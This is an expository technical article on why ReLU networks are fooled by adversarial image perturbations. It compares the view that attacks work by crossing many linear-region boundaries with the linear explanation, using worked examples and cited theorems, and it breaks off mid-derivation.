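# Adversarial examples and the boundaries between a network's linear regions

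## Linear regions, activation boundaries and adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly and deliberately so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. The input is usually a photograph. The altered copy looks the same to a person, but a classifier that labelled the original correctly gives the copy a different label, often with high confidence. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) credits the discovery to earlier work by Szegedy and colleagues, who also noticed that one altered image will often fool several networks with different architectures and different training data.

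Researchers still disagree about what causes adversarial examples. Many of the networks they study use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions and computes a single linear function on each. One hypothesis is that a small change fools the network by carrying the input across many region boundaries, so that many units switch on or off at once. A rival view is that no crossing is needed, because a linear function of many inputs is already sensitive enough to small changes. Others treat the crossings as a by-product and attribute adversarial examples to how steep the function is, how fast its slope changes, or the features the network has learned.

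### Budgets and attacks

The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change the attacker may make, measured in a stated norm. In the maximum norm (L∞), the attacker may change every pixel by up to ε. In the Euclidean norm (L2), ε limits the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The same change can have very different sizes in the two norms. An image from MNIST, the standard small test set of handwritten digits, has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, so a change of 0.1 in every pixel has size 0.1 in the maximum norm and 2.8 in the Euclidean norm.

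The robustness of a classifier at an input x is the smallest ε at which some permitted change alters the predicted class. Lim, Urtasun and Yumer (2020), in *Hierarchical Verification for Adversarial Robustness*, note that finding this number exactly is NP-hard, which makes it infeasible in practice for large networks. So people test robustness by attacking the network. Singla and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates Against Adversarial Examples for ReLU Networks*, point out that a successful attack gives only an upper bound on the distance. A failed attack gives no bound, because it may have missed an adversarial example.

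The fast gradient sign method, FGSM, is the one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues. It computes the gradient of the training loss J with respect to the input and moves every pixel by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss:

η = ε · sign(∇ₓJ)

This is the most damaging change the budget allows for a linear two-class classifier, but for a deep network it is a guess based on the slope at the starting point. The guess is often a good one. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues used it with ε = 0.25, on pixels running from 0 to 1, to make a maxout network (a close relative of a ReLU network) misclassify 89.4% of altered MNIST digits. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) describes a Euclidean variant that divides the gradient by its length instead of taking signs.

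*Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* reports ImageNet error rates under FGSM that stayed between about 63% and 69% as ε ranged from 2 to 32 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale. These figures give little support to the claim in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) that a larger ε raises the success rate while making the change more visible. FGSM takes a single step based on the slope at the original input, and that slope is reliable only while the function stays linear. This may be why making ε sixteen times as large had so little effect.

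Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the many-step version. It repeatedly computes the gradient at the current point and takes a small step. If a step leaves the permitted set, PGD moves the input back to the nearest point inside. Most implementations start from a random point in the set and keep the best of several tries.

AutoAttack is a fixed set of four attacks: two forms of PGD that adjust their own step size, an attack that searches for the smallest input change that alters the prediction, and a random search that uses no gradients. A prediction counts as robust only if all four fail. Because AutoAttack needs no tuning, results from different papers are roughly comparable. However, it doesn't take into account how a particular defence works, and an adaptive attack, which is designed for a specific defence, can often succeed where AutoAttack fails.

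### How ReLU units cut up the input space

Take a unit in the first hidden layer. It computes w·x + b, a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, and outputs that number if it is positive and zero if not. The inputs at which w·x + b = 0 form a hyperplane, which is a line when there are two inputs and a plane when there are three. On one side of it the unit is on, on the other it is off. This surface is the unit's activation boundary. (Some authors write ridge, polytope boundary or nonlinearity.)

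An input's activation pattern is the list of which units in the whole network are on and which are off for that input. A unit that is on copies its input and a unit that is off outputs zero, so once the pattern is fixed, every layer multiplies by a fixed matrix and adds a fixed vector. Together, the layers compute a single function of the same form, Wx + c. Strictly speaking, this function is affine rather than linear, but the field calls it linear. The inputs that share a pattern form a linear region. Each unit contributes one inequality to the region's definition, so the region is an intersection of half-spaces. It is therefore convex, which means that a straight line that leaves the region never re-enters it. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) proves that the regions are convex for networks of any depth. Linear regions are also commonly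 called polytopes because of their shape.

Within a region, the gradient of the output with respect to the input, here called the slope, is constant. Hanin and Rolnick use a formula for the slope based on routes from the input to the output that pass through one unit per layer. A route is open if every unit on it is on. The slope is the sum, over all open routes, of the product of the weights along each route. When a unit switches on at its boundary, the open routes through it join the sum, and the slope jumps by the amount they add.

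Units in deeper layers also have boundaries, and these bend. Suppose a second-layer unit receives ReLU(x₁) and ReLU(x₂) and switches on when their sum exceeds 1. Where both inputs are positive, its boundary is the diagonal x₁ + x₂ = 1. Where x₁ is negative, the first ReLU outputs zero, so the boundary is the horizontal line x₂ = 1. Where x₂ is negative, it is the vertical line x₁ = 1. The pieces meet at corners (0, 1) and (1, 0), which lie on x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 0, the boundaries of the two first-layer units.

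In general, a deep unit works on the outputs of earlier units, so inside any one region of the earlier layers it computes a linear function of x and its boundary is flat. Where an earlier unit switches, that linear function changes and the boundary bends. Lim and colleagues describe the result as a nested arrangement, in which the first layer cuts the space with hyperplanes and each later layer cuts every existing piece with hyperplanes of its own. Rolnick and Körding (2019), in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, proved that for almost all fully connected networks a boundary bends exactly where it meets the boundary of a unit in an earlier layer, assuming that neighbouring regions have different linear functions. How sharply it bends depends on the weight between the two units, and they used this to infer weights from boundaries. Their algorithm recovered the first layer of networks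 with two, three and four layers using only the outputs for chosen inputs, so the boundaries are a real feature of the function that can be found without access to the weights.

### When a boundary leaves no trace

That assumption about neighbouring regions can fail. The definition of a region also varies. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, found six definitions in common use, no two of them equivalent. Two are based on activation patterns and four only on the function the network computes. The pattern-based definitions always give at least as many regions as the others. For one toy network with two inputs and six hidden units, the six definitions give 7, 5, 4, 3, 3 and 3 regions. The 7 includes activation patterns that occur only on sets with no area. Here, "linear region" has the second meaning,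 which excludes those patterns and gives 5.

The counts of activation patterns and linear regions differ when units switch without causing a kink in the output. A unit whose output weight is zero can switch without any effect. Units that share a boundary can also cancel. For example, ReLU(u) − ReLU(−u) equals u, which is a straight line through the point where both units switch. In a deep network, an entire layer may be off over some range of inputs, making the output constant there, so that many activation patterns lie in one linear region.

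Hanin and Rolnick show that such cases are mostly exceptions. As long as every layer has at least one unit on, two different patterns give two different slopes for all weights outside a set of measure zero, which randomly drawn weights have no chance of falling in. For practical purposes, then, activation regions and linear regions coincide. But the result guarantees only that the slopes differ, not by how much. A boundary where the slope changes by a millionth adds as much to the count as one where the slope reverses.

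### Activation boundaries and decision boundaries

A classifier computes one score per class and picks the highest. The decision boundary between classes i and j is the set of inputs at which their scores are equal, fᵢ(x) − fⱼ(x) = 0. Crossing it changes the label but generally not the slope. The slope changes at activation boundaries, generally without a change of label.

A network's scores are linear within a region, so a decision boundary is flat there and can bend only where it meets an activation boundary. A region may contain part of a decision boundary or none. Singla and Feizi use this structure to guarantee a minimum distance from an input x to its nearest adversarial example. If that example lies inside the region around x, the local linear function gives a lower bound on its distance. If it lies outside, it is at least as far away as the region's nearest face. The smaller of these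 two distances is therefore a lower bound in either case.

### Splitting a change in the output

Let f be the score of the correct class minus the score of a rival class, so that the rival scores higher when f is below zero. The attacker adds d to the input x. Suppose the straight path x + td, with t running from 0 to 1, crosses activation boundaries at t₁ < t₂ < … < t_K. The number K is the crossing count. Let g₀ be the slope of f in the starting region and gₖ the slope after the k-th crossing.

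Between crossings f changes at the constant rate gₖ·d. With t₀ = 0 and t_{K+1} = 1, adding up the stretches gives

f(x + d) − f(x) = Σₖ₌₀ᴷ (tₖ₊₁ − tₖ) gₖ·d

Now write every slope as the starting slope plus all the slope changes so far. A slope change that occurs at tₖ stays in force for the rest of the line, which is a fraction 1 − tₖ of it. Collecting terms,

f(x + d) − f(x) = g₀·d + Σₖ₌₁ᴷ (1 − tₖ)(gₖ − gₖ₋₁)·d

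The term g₀·d is the change predicted from the gradient at x alone, and the sum is the change added by the crossings. The identity is exact for any ReLU network and any d.

The route formula says what a single crossing is worth. Let z be the unit that switches, ∇z the gradient of the number that enters its ReLU, and v the summed weight of the open routes from that unit to the output. If the unit switches on, the slope gains v∇z, and ∇z·d is positive because the unit's input was rising through zero. If it switches off, the slope loses v∇z, and ∇z·d is negative. Either way the crossing contributes

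(1 − t) · v · |∇z·d|

A crossing has a larger effect if it comes early, if d strongly changes the unit's pre-activation, and if the unit strongly affects the score. The effect has the same sign as v, so crossings with negative v help the attacker and those with positive v hinder the attack. Many crossings of both kinds can largely cancel out. The crossing count K does not capture the size or sign of these effects.

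The share of the change attributed to crossings depends on which endpoint the calculation starts from. Starting from x + d instead of the original input x gives the same crossings weights of tₖ instead of 1 − tₖ and uses a different starting slope, so the shares can differ even though the total change is the same.

### A worked example

Take a network with two inputs and two hidden units,

f(x) = 1 − 2·ReLU(x₁ − 0.2) − 6·ReLU(x₂ − 0.1)

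at the input x = (0.5, 0), with the change d = (0.1, 0.2). At x the first unit is on with value 0.3 and the second is off, so f = 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. At x + d = (0.6, 0.2) both are on, with values 0.4 and 0.1, so f = 1 − 0.8 − 0.6 = −0.4. The label has changed.

The starting slope is g₀ = (−2, 0), which gives g₀·d = −0.2. That change alone would leave f at 0.2 and would not change the label. The line crosses one activation boundary, x₂ = 0.1, at t = 0.5. There the slope changes by (0, −6) to (−2, −6), which contributes 0.5 × (0, −6)·(0.1, 0.2) = −0.6. The two terms add up to −0.8, which matches the total change in f. At the activation boundary f is still 0.3, and the line reaches the decision boundary later, at t ≈ 0.71.

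In this example, crossing one activation boundary accounted for three quarters of the effect. It also shortens the distance the attacker has to move the input. The nearest point on the decision boundary is (0.55, 0.15), which is on the far side of the activation boundary, at a Euclidean distance of about 0.16 from x. The slope at x would put the decision boundary 0.2 away, at (0.7, 0). Singla and Feizi's safe distance is 0.1, the distance from x to the nearest face of its linear region.

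In the same example, FGSM with a maximum-norm budget of 0.15 fails even though an adversarial example lies within that budget. The second unit is off at x, so the gradient's second component is zero, and the attack raises x₁ to 0.65 but leaves x₂ unchanged. That gives f = 0.1, whereas f = −0.2 at (0.65, 0.15), which is also within the budget. PGD started from x gets stuck at the same point as FGSM. If it starts from a random point within the budget, it has a one-in-six chance of starting beyond the boundary at x₂ = 0.1, where the gradient leads it to increase x₂ as well.

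Adding a hundred more units of the form 0.001·ReLU(x₂ − s), with the thresholds s spread evenly between 0 and 0.2, leaves f(x) at 0.4 because all of them are off at x. They all switch on along the way, so the crossing count rises from 1 to 101 and the final output changes from −0.4 to −0.39. Together, the hundred new crossings contribute 0.01, in the wrong direction for the attacker, compared with 0.6 for the original crossing. The second network is therefore very slightly less exposed than the first, though a comparison by crossing count would rate it a hundred times more exposed.

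The original network also has an adversarial example within the starting region. The change (0.25, 0) crosses no activation boundary but takes f from 0.4 to −0.1. Its length is 0.25, only slightly more than d, which is 0.22.

### How large the regions are

Stargalla and colleagues prove that counting all of a network's linear regions exactly is #P-hard, and so believed to be intractable, even with one hidden layer. But counting the boundaries along a line is easy, and there is a good rule of thumb for how many to expect an ordinary attack to cross.

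In principle, N units allow up to 2ᴺ activation patterns, and a known construction packs a sawtooth with 2ⁿ teeth into 3n + 4 units. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) showed that adding modest random noise to the weights and biases of that construction destroys most of the teeth. It also proved that, for randomly initialised networks, the average number of regions along a line segment grows only in proportion to the number of units and the length of the segment. A unit switches many times along a line only if its input crosses zero many times, which rarely happens when gradients are of moderate size, so each unit adds a roughly constant number of crossings. The survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) describes this growth as independent of depth.

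Hanin and Rolnick then tested small fully connected networks trained on MNIST to 95–98% test accuracy. Along lines through the origin and a random training image, the number of regions started very close to the number of units. It dipped early in training and then recovered, staying within a small factor of the number of units through 20 epochs (passes over the training data). In their companion paper on activation patterns, they trained a 96-unit network on MNIST with some of the labels scrambled. The number of regions per line was slightly higher when the network had more to memorise, but still close to 96.

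The distance from x to the nearest activation boundary has an exact formula,

distance = min over units z of |z(x)| / ‖∇z(x)‖

where z(x) is again the number that enters the unit's ReLU. In the worked example this is the smaller of 0.3 and 0.1. Hanin and Rolnick measured it at 10,000 random points with MNIST-like statistics and found averages between about 0.4/N and 1.5/N throughout training, with similar results at real training and test images. For a network with three layers of 64 units, N is 192 and the range is roughly 0.002 to 0.008. Only a lower bound of order 1/N has a proof behind it, and that proof needs assumptions about gradients and biases which are secure at initialisation and merely plausible afterwards. The averages also hide a wide spread, since distances from single points varied over many orders of magnitude. These are networks of a few hundred units at most, from 2019,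 and whether the constants carry over to large convolutional networks is a separate question. Nor do the averages say much about where the boundaries lie relative to the data: Zhu, Lin and Tang (2020), in *Bounding the Number of Linear Regions in Local Area for Neural Networks*, saw them drift away from the training points in a small test on shrunken MNIST digits.

Hanin and Rolnick suggest that this distance gives a heuristic lower limit for the distance to an adversarial example, because two inputs closer than that probably share a region and so are unlikely to receive different labels. The step from sharing a region to sharing a label is weak, since a decision boundary can pass through a region. The limit is also very low. With pixels between 0 and 1, an FGSM change with ε = 0.1 can have a Euclidean length of 2.8, about 350 to 1,300 times the typical distance to the nearest region boundary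 in the 192-unit network. Few changes point straight at the nearest boundary, and a random direction in 784 dimensions approaches any given flat surface about 28 times more slowly than the direct route. Even allowing for this, the change is more than ten times too long to stay in its region.

In networks like these, almost any change of the usual size crosses boundaries, whether or not it fools the network. A difference in activation pattern between an adversarial example and its original is therefore weak evidence for the crossing hypothesis. Comparing adversarial changes with harmless ones of the same length would give better evidence. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports an early comparison of this kind, in which FGSM directions crossed more boundaries than random directions.

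## The view that attacks work by crossing many boundaries

If attack directions cross unusually many boundaries, the crossings themselves may fool the network. At the end of *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, a paper on another subject, Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) asked whether adversarial examples work because the change takes the input across many polytope boundaries, and whether knowing this could help defend networks. They left the question open and ran no attacks. A fuller version of the idea appears in a reply to the forum post where they first published the work in September 2022.

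### The polytope lens and the reply

The paper belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what a network has learned by examining its internal parts. Many researchers in that field treat directions as the basic unit. They describe a hidden layer's outputs as a vector whose direction represents a feature, such as fur, and whose length represents how strongly the feature is present. Black and colleagues objected that lengthening a vector can push later units over their thresholds, changing what the vector means. When they scaled up a hidden layer's activations for a photograph of a cougar, the network labelled it a cheetah. They proposed groups of neighbouring polytopes as a better unit.

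The main argument for the crossing view also comes from their reasoning. The activation patterns of two regions that share a boundary differ by one unit, so the network computes nearly the same linear function on both, unless that unit has unusually large weights. The more units differ between two patterns, the more the two functions should differ on average. A short step that switches many units would then reach a region where the network computes a very different function.

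The reply came from Lee Sharkey, one of the paper's two joint first authors. A reader had suggested that adversarial examples might come from the outermost, unbounded regions, where the linear functions run on to ever more extreme values. Sharkey thought this possible. His intuition was that some small changes will happen to point in directions that cross lots of boundaries, so that later activations point in quite different directions. He added that this was "somewhat tautological", because units turning on and off are what defines the boundaries. (Another comment in the thread brought up tent activations, which return to zero for large inputs.)

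### How a few switches could become many

Sharkey's reply gives the start and end of the process, and the steps between them would be as follows. The attacker adds d to the input, which changes the first layer's ReLU inputs by W₁d, where W₁ is the layer's weight matrix. Each pixel changes only slightly, but a unit sums over all the pixels, so its total can change a lot. A few units whose totals were close to zero switch on or off. The second layer then receives a different vector, which changes its ReLU inputs and switches some of its units too. The same happens in each later layer.

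For layer ℓ, let Dₗ be a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each that is off. In a network with L hidden layers, the slopes of all the class scores together form the matrix

W_{L+1} D_L W_L ⋯ D₁ W₁

The attack leaves the weights alone but changes entries in the D matrices, so the product can become a different linear map.

How far the disturbance can grow depends on the weights, because a weight matrix can enlarge the difference between two inputs and a ReLU cannot. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues, 2026) uses a bound for networks with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. If no weight matrix stretches a vector by more than a factor α, a change of size δ can grow to at most (1 + α)^(ℓ−1) δ by the time it enters layer ℓ. With α = 1, that is a factor of 512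 on entering the tenth layer. Real changes may grow far less than this worst case.

A small network shows the mechanism at its most favourable. It has a single input x and one first-layer unit, a = ReLU(x − 0.1), which feeds three second-layer units:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(10a − 0.2) − ReLU(10a − 0.4) − ReLU(10a − 0.6)

At x = 0 every unit is off, f is 1 and the slope is zero. As x increases to 0.2, the first unit switches on at 0.1 and leaves the slope at zero. The other three switch on at 0.12, 0.14 and 0.16, which changes the slope to −10, −20 and −30 in turn, and f ends at −0.8. With the starting slope, f would not have changed, so the crossings account for the whole drop of 1.8.

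In the identity for output change, the first crossing contributes zero because the slope is still zero just after it. Yet if the first unit had stayed off, none of the others would have switched. The identity gives the right total for all the crossings, but it doesn't show which switches caused others.

In a real network, later units can also switch when no earlier unit does, because d reaches them through the units that stay on. One could separate the two effects by holding the early layers' activation pattern fixed, passing the change through, and counting how many later units still switch. The cascade, in the strict sense, is the additional switching that occurs when the early layers' pattern is allowed to change. Crossing a boundary also doesn't make the output jump by itself, because a ReLU outputs zero at the moment it switches, and its effect grows only as the input moves past the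 boundary.

The success of many-step attacks also supports this view. On a linear two-class classifier, FGSM does as much damage as a maximum-norm budget allows, so PGD would gain nothing by recomputing the gradient. In practice, PGD usually does better than FGSM with the same budget. The network's slope must therefore change within the budget, and in a ReLU network it can change only at activation boundaries. This is good evidence that crossings help attackers find stronger perturbations, but it doesn't show how much of the damage comes from the crossings.

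### Do boundaries follow the classes?

Black and colleagues tested whether boundaries are related to what an image shows. They expected a trained network to put more boundaries between images of different classes than between images of the same class. One reason is that a ReLU can fold the data, separating classes that no flat surface could separate before. Another is that networks often store more features than they have dimensions, so the features overlap, and a threshold can stop one feature from activating another.

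One study compared the hidden activations that pairs of images produced at a given layer of InceptionV1, a convolutional image classifier. For each pair, it counted the units from that layer to the output whose on/off state differed, then divided by the Euclidean distance between the two activation vectors to get a density of boundaries. It divided by distance because images of different classes also lie further apart, and a longer line would cross more boundaries anyway. The density was lower for pairs from the same class in the trained network, but not in an untrained one.

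Black and colleagues call the difference "small, but significant". Chance alone would very rarely produce a test statistic this far from zero (t = −14.7). The difference was larger in layers closer to the output, and they found much the same result when they followed a path between two images instead of comparing only its ends.

So training does arrange boundaries partly by class. The crossing view depends on this, because otherwise crossings would have little to do with labels. But the result is only weak evidence about attacks. The pairs were photographs of different things, which are much farther apart than an image and its adversarial copy. The measurements were also made in the space of hidden activations, and the effect was weakest in the lower layers, which are closest to the pixels an attacker controls.

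A second experiment supported the theory less well. Black and colleagues lengthened and shortened a hidden activation vector and tracked the boundary density and the class scores. They expected the predicted class to change where boundaries were dense. Instead, the density peaked about halfway between the origin and the original vector, and it fell as they lengthened the vector. The predicted class still changed often at these longer lengths, where boundaries were sparse. They suggest that a small change in the function applied to a long vector can still move the vector a long way.

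That result is hard to reconcile with Sharkey's reply. If adversarial examples arise far from the origin, they arise where there were few boundaries to cross in this experiment. But the experiment scaled a whole hidden vector, whereas an adversarial attack makes a small change to an image, so the result is weak evidence against the crossing view as well.

### Four claims behind one phrase

Sharkey was right about the tautology, at least in part. If "the later activations are very different" means that many units have switched, then "the change crossed many boundaries" is the same statement in other words. Other parts of the idea could turn out false. Activations can change direction without any unit switching, since a linear map can turn a small difference into a large one. Many units can also switch with hardly any effect on the output. "Attacks work by crossing boundaries" could mean any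 of the following, from weakest to strongest:

1. Adversarial changes cross activation boundaries.
2. They cross more boundaries than comparable harmless changes do.
3. The crossings, and not the starting slope, supply most of the change in the output.
4. A network with fewer boundaries near its data would be harder to fool.

The first is nearly trivial, since almost any change of the usual size crosses boundaries. In *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*, Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019) measured the distance from 10,000 test images to the nearest activation boundary in a four-layer MNIST network with 98% accuracy. The median Euclidean distance was 0.0006, and the largest was 0.0091. Measured as the sum of absolute pixel changes, the median distance was 0.0053, so changing one well-chosen pixel by two grey levels out of 255 can be enough to switch a unit for half of the images.

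No two of the 10,000 test images shared a linear region, so even two nearly identical images of a 3 had at least one boundary between them. Refuting the claim that ordinary attacks cross boundaries would require many successful adversarial examples with the same activation patterns as their originals. Because linear regions are convex, comparing the patterns of the original and the adversarial example is enough to check whether the straight line between them crosses a boundary.

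### More crossings than harmless changes

The second claim, that attacks cross more boundaries than comparable harmless changes, depends on what counts as comparable. A harmless change should at least have the same length as the attack, measured in the same norm. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* reports that FGSM directions cross more boundaries than random ones, which is direct evidence for the claim. The claim would be wrong if this difference disappeared when attacks were compared with better-matched harmless changes.

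A random direction is a rather weak comparison for an attack, because in high dimensions it hardly changes the inputs to the ReLUs. An attack is built from the gradient of the loss, which combines the gradients of units that matter to the output. It therefore tends to move those units further and push more of them through zero, whether or not the switching helps fool the network. A stricter comparison would be to reverse the attack d. The change −d has the same length and the same initial slope with the opposite sign, but at first it makes the correct answer more secure. If −d crossed as many boundaries as d, the high count would reflect how much gradient directions move units, rather than anything specific to fooling the network.

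*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* draws the stronger conclusion that the excess falsifies the basic assumption of Goodfellow and colleagues' linear explanation. But that explanation requires only that the slope at the original image predict the change in the output reasonably well, not that the image and its adversarial copy lie in the same linear region. A function with many slight kinks can meet that requirement.

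### The share of the change that crossings supply

The number of boundaries an attack crosses therefore doesn't settle whether the third claim is true. As Sharkey noted elsewhere in the thread, the difference across one boundary can be arbitrarily large if the weights are unbounded, so even when an attack crosses few boundaries, most of its effect could still come from one of them.

*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) gives a mathematical case where attacks succeed because of the network's slope at the starting input. The paper studies networks with independent random Gaussian weights and a fixed number of layers, for a large range of layer widths. It proves that small changes to the input produce large changes in the output, and the proof shows that this happens because the networks compute functions very close to linear.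 Wide networks of this sort have many boundaries, so a small change will usually switch many units on or off, but together these switches barely change the slope. The result is limited because the networks are untrained, and training could easily produce units whose effects add up instead of cancelling.

We can test the third claim by comparing the score change predicted by the starting slope, g₀·d, with the real change. *Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples* (2015) describes an early comparison of this type, between the score change a hypothetical linear classifier would give and the real change in a convolutional network's score. If g₀·d accounts for most of the drop in typical successful attacks, the claim is false for those attacks, however many boundaries they cross. The claim is also false if the slope predicts a larger drop than the attack achieves, because the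 crossings then push the score back up on balance.

### From explanation to defence

Even if crossings supply most of the change, removing boundaries may not make a network robust, because the new network will also have different slopes. In the small cascade network above, the whole drop came from crossings, and f reached zero at x ≈ 0.173. The straight line 1 − 9x has no boundaries and has the same values as the network at x = 0 and x = 0.2, but it reaches zero at x ≈ 0.111, so a smaller perturbation is enough for the attack.

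Lee and colleagues point out that a stable slope can be large or small, and that a large slope helps an attacker whether or not it is stable. Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation starts from linear models, which have adversarial examples but no activation boundaries. Lee and colleagues also trained a network to have larger linear regions, which lowered its accuracy by one percentage point, and found visually similar digits, such as a 1 and a 7, inside the same region. No boundary lies between two such images, so the network can distinguish them only through the slope within that region.

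The fourth claim could still be generally true of the networks people train in practice, and Fahradyan and colleagues offer recent evidence for it. They measure local complexity by placing a small frame of points around an input, passing the points through the network and counting the units that are on for some points and off for others. They study massive activations, a few hidden values that are orders of magnitude larger than the rest. These values can keep an input far from the units' boundaries, so setting them to zero should bring the boundaries closer to the input.

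In ViT Tiny, a small image transformer, zeroing the four largest activations raised local complexity from 47.6 to 62.0 and lowered the share of predictions that stayed the same under attack from 39.8% to 21.9%. Zeroing four random activations changed little. Two language models showed the same pattern. In a small GPT, local complexity rose from 11.7 to 43.1 and the share of unchanged predictions fell from 59.4% to 2.0%.

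This is an intervention, so it is better evidence than a correlation. But it also damages the network. Accuracy without any attack fell from 71.9% to 59.4% in the image model and from 63.5% to 26.0% in the GPT. A damaged network may be easier to push from one answer to another for reasons unrelated to boundaries, and zeroing large activations also changes the slopes. A cleaner test would move the boundaries away from the data while keeping accuracy and the slope at each input about the same. If the network were then no more robust to AutoAttack and adaptive attacks, that would be strong evidence against the fourth claim.

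## The view that attacks need no crossings

Logistic regression classifies an image by a single weighted sum of its pixels. It has no hidden units and therefore no activation boundaries, but it is still easy to fool. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on clean digits and 99% on digits altered by FGSM with ε = 0.25. They concluded that linear behaviour in a high-dimensional space is enough to cause adversarial examples, and that deep networks are vulnerable because they too behave almost linearly. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, called this linear explanation "currently generally accepted".

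### Many small changes that add up

A linear classifier computes the score w·x + b, so adding a change d to the image changes the score by w·d. If the attacker may change each input by up to ε, the most damaging change is ε·sign(w) to raise the score, or −ε·sign(w) to lower it. Every input then pushes the score in the same direction. With n inputs and an average weight size of m, the score changes by εmn, which grows with n even when ε stays fixed.

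A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, because each pixel has three colour values. Suppose a linear classifier's weights all have size 0.01 and the budget is 8/255, or about 0.031. Changing one input by the full budget changes the score by about 0.0003. If all 3,072 changes move the score in the same direction, it changes by about 0.96. If the attacker picks the signs at random, most of the changes cancel and the score typically changes by about 0.017. The ratio is the square root of 3,072, or about 55. Neither attack crosses a boundary between linear regions, because a linear classifier has only one region.

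This also explains why random noise is a poor substitute for an attack. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on digits with random noise of ±ε added to every pixel, and FGSM still fooled it on 86.2% of the test digits, almost as often as it fooled a network trained without noise.

A change of 0.96 alters the label only if it exceeds the original score, and high dimension alone doesn't make that score small. Suppose the inputs typically lie 0.25 above or below zero. If their signs are unrelated to the signs of the weights, the original score w·x is typically about 0.14, and the change is seven times as large. If every input has the same sign as its weight, the score is 7.7, and the change removes only an eighth of it. In that case the score grows with n just as fast as the change does. So the linear explanation also depends on scores being small compared with what the weights could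 produce.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks share this weakness because their designers make them nearly linear so that they are easier to train. Even sigmoid networks, which look much less linear than ReLU networks, operate mostly in the range where the sigmoid is almost straight. As evidence, they showed that FGSM, which uses only the slope at the original image, fooled many kinds of network. With ε = 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, FGSM changed the label that the image classifier GoogLeNet gave to a photograph.

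A successful FGSM attack is weaker evidence than the logistic regression result. It shows that the starting slope points in a useful direction, but the score could still fall much further than the slope predicts. But as the previous section explained, the high crossing counts in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* don't refute the linear explanation either.

The linear explanation also suggests a different remedy. On the crossing view, a network with fewer boundaries near its data should be harder to fool, whereas Goodfellow and colleagues wanted networks to be less linear. They noted that a linear model can't be constant around each training image and still give different images different scores, but a network with enough hidden units can. A ReLU network can do this only if its slope changes somewhere between the images, and its slope can change only at activation boundaries.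 The two remedies are therefore compatible only if those boundaries lie well away from the images.

### A random network with one hidden layer

Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, proved a version of the linear explanation for an untrained network:

f(x) = (1/√N) Σᵢ aᵢ ReLU(wᵢ·x)

The sign of f is the predicted class. The N weight vectors wᵢ are random Gaussian vectors of length about 1, and each aᵢ is +1 or −1 with equal chance. The input x has n entries and length √n, so a typical entry has size 1. The proof requires the number of hidden units to exceed the number of inputs by a factor of order log² n, but to stay far below exponential in n. A single step along the gradient then very probably changes the sign of f. The step's length stays below a constant as n grows, so its size relative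 to the input shrinks like 1/√n.

The score f(x) is of order 1 because the random signs aᵢ make the units' outputs mostly cancel. The gradient at x also has length of order 1, and it stays almost constant throughout a ball around x that is much wider than the step. A score of about 1 that falls at a rate of about 1 therefore reaches zero after a distance of about 1.

The slope stays almost the same even though units switch along the way. Each unit's input wᵢ·x behaves like a draw from a standard normal distribution, and a fixed change of length R typically moves it by R/√n. A unit is therefore likely to switch only if its input was already within about R/√n of zero. Bubeck and colleagues show that the chance of a switch is at most R√(2 log n / n) + 1/n. Each switch adds a term aᵢwᵢ/√N to the slope or removes one, and because these terms point in unrelated directions, their sum is small.

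For example, in a network with 3,072 inputs and 200,000 hidden units, the score f and its slope both typically have size 0.7. For an input of length 55, a step of length 1 is therefore about enough to bring f to zero. That step switches roughly 0.6% of the units, so it crosses about 1,150 activation boundaries. Together these crossings change the slope by about 11% of its length. Nearly all of that change is at right angles to the attack, so the crossings account for less than 1% of the change in the score, and the starting slope accounts for the rest.

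The full proof is harder because the gradient depends on the weights, so the attack isn't a fixed direction. Bubeck and colleagues had to show that the slope is stable for every change in the ball at once. They did this for a fine grid of points, then showed that at most 4n units can switch between a grid point and the points very close to it. That is a small share of the units only if N is much larger than n, which is why the theorem has a width condition.

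The constants in the proof are so loose that, for the network with 3,072 inputs, the bound on the slope change is far larger than the slope itself and guarantees nothing. The experiments are more informative. With one hidden layer and more than 50 inputs and 50 units, a gradient step changed the sign for every input tested. At 50 inputs this is weak evidence, since the search allowed steps longer than the input. But the average step needed stayed about the same as n grew, as the theorem predicts. Networks with up to six hidden layers behaved the same way once they were large enough.

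Bubeck and colleagues also note that the attacker could use the direction Σ aᵢwᵢ instead of the gradient. This direction doesn't depend on x, so it fools the network on most inputs, even though each input has different activation boundaries around it. That is hard to explain if attacks succeed by crossing whichever boundaries are close.

### Deeper random networks

Bartlett and colleagues extended the one-step attack to any fixed number of layers. They wrote the difference between the slopes at two inputs x and y as a sum with one term per hidden layer:

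∇f(x) − ∇f(y) = Σⱼ Aⱼ(x) · (Dⱼ(x) − Dⱼ(y)) · Bⱼ(y)

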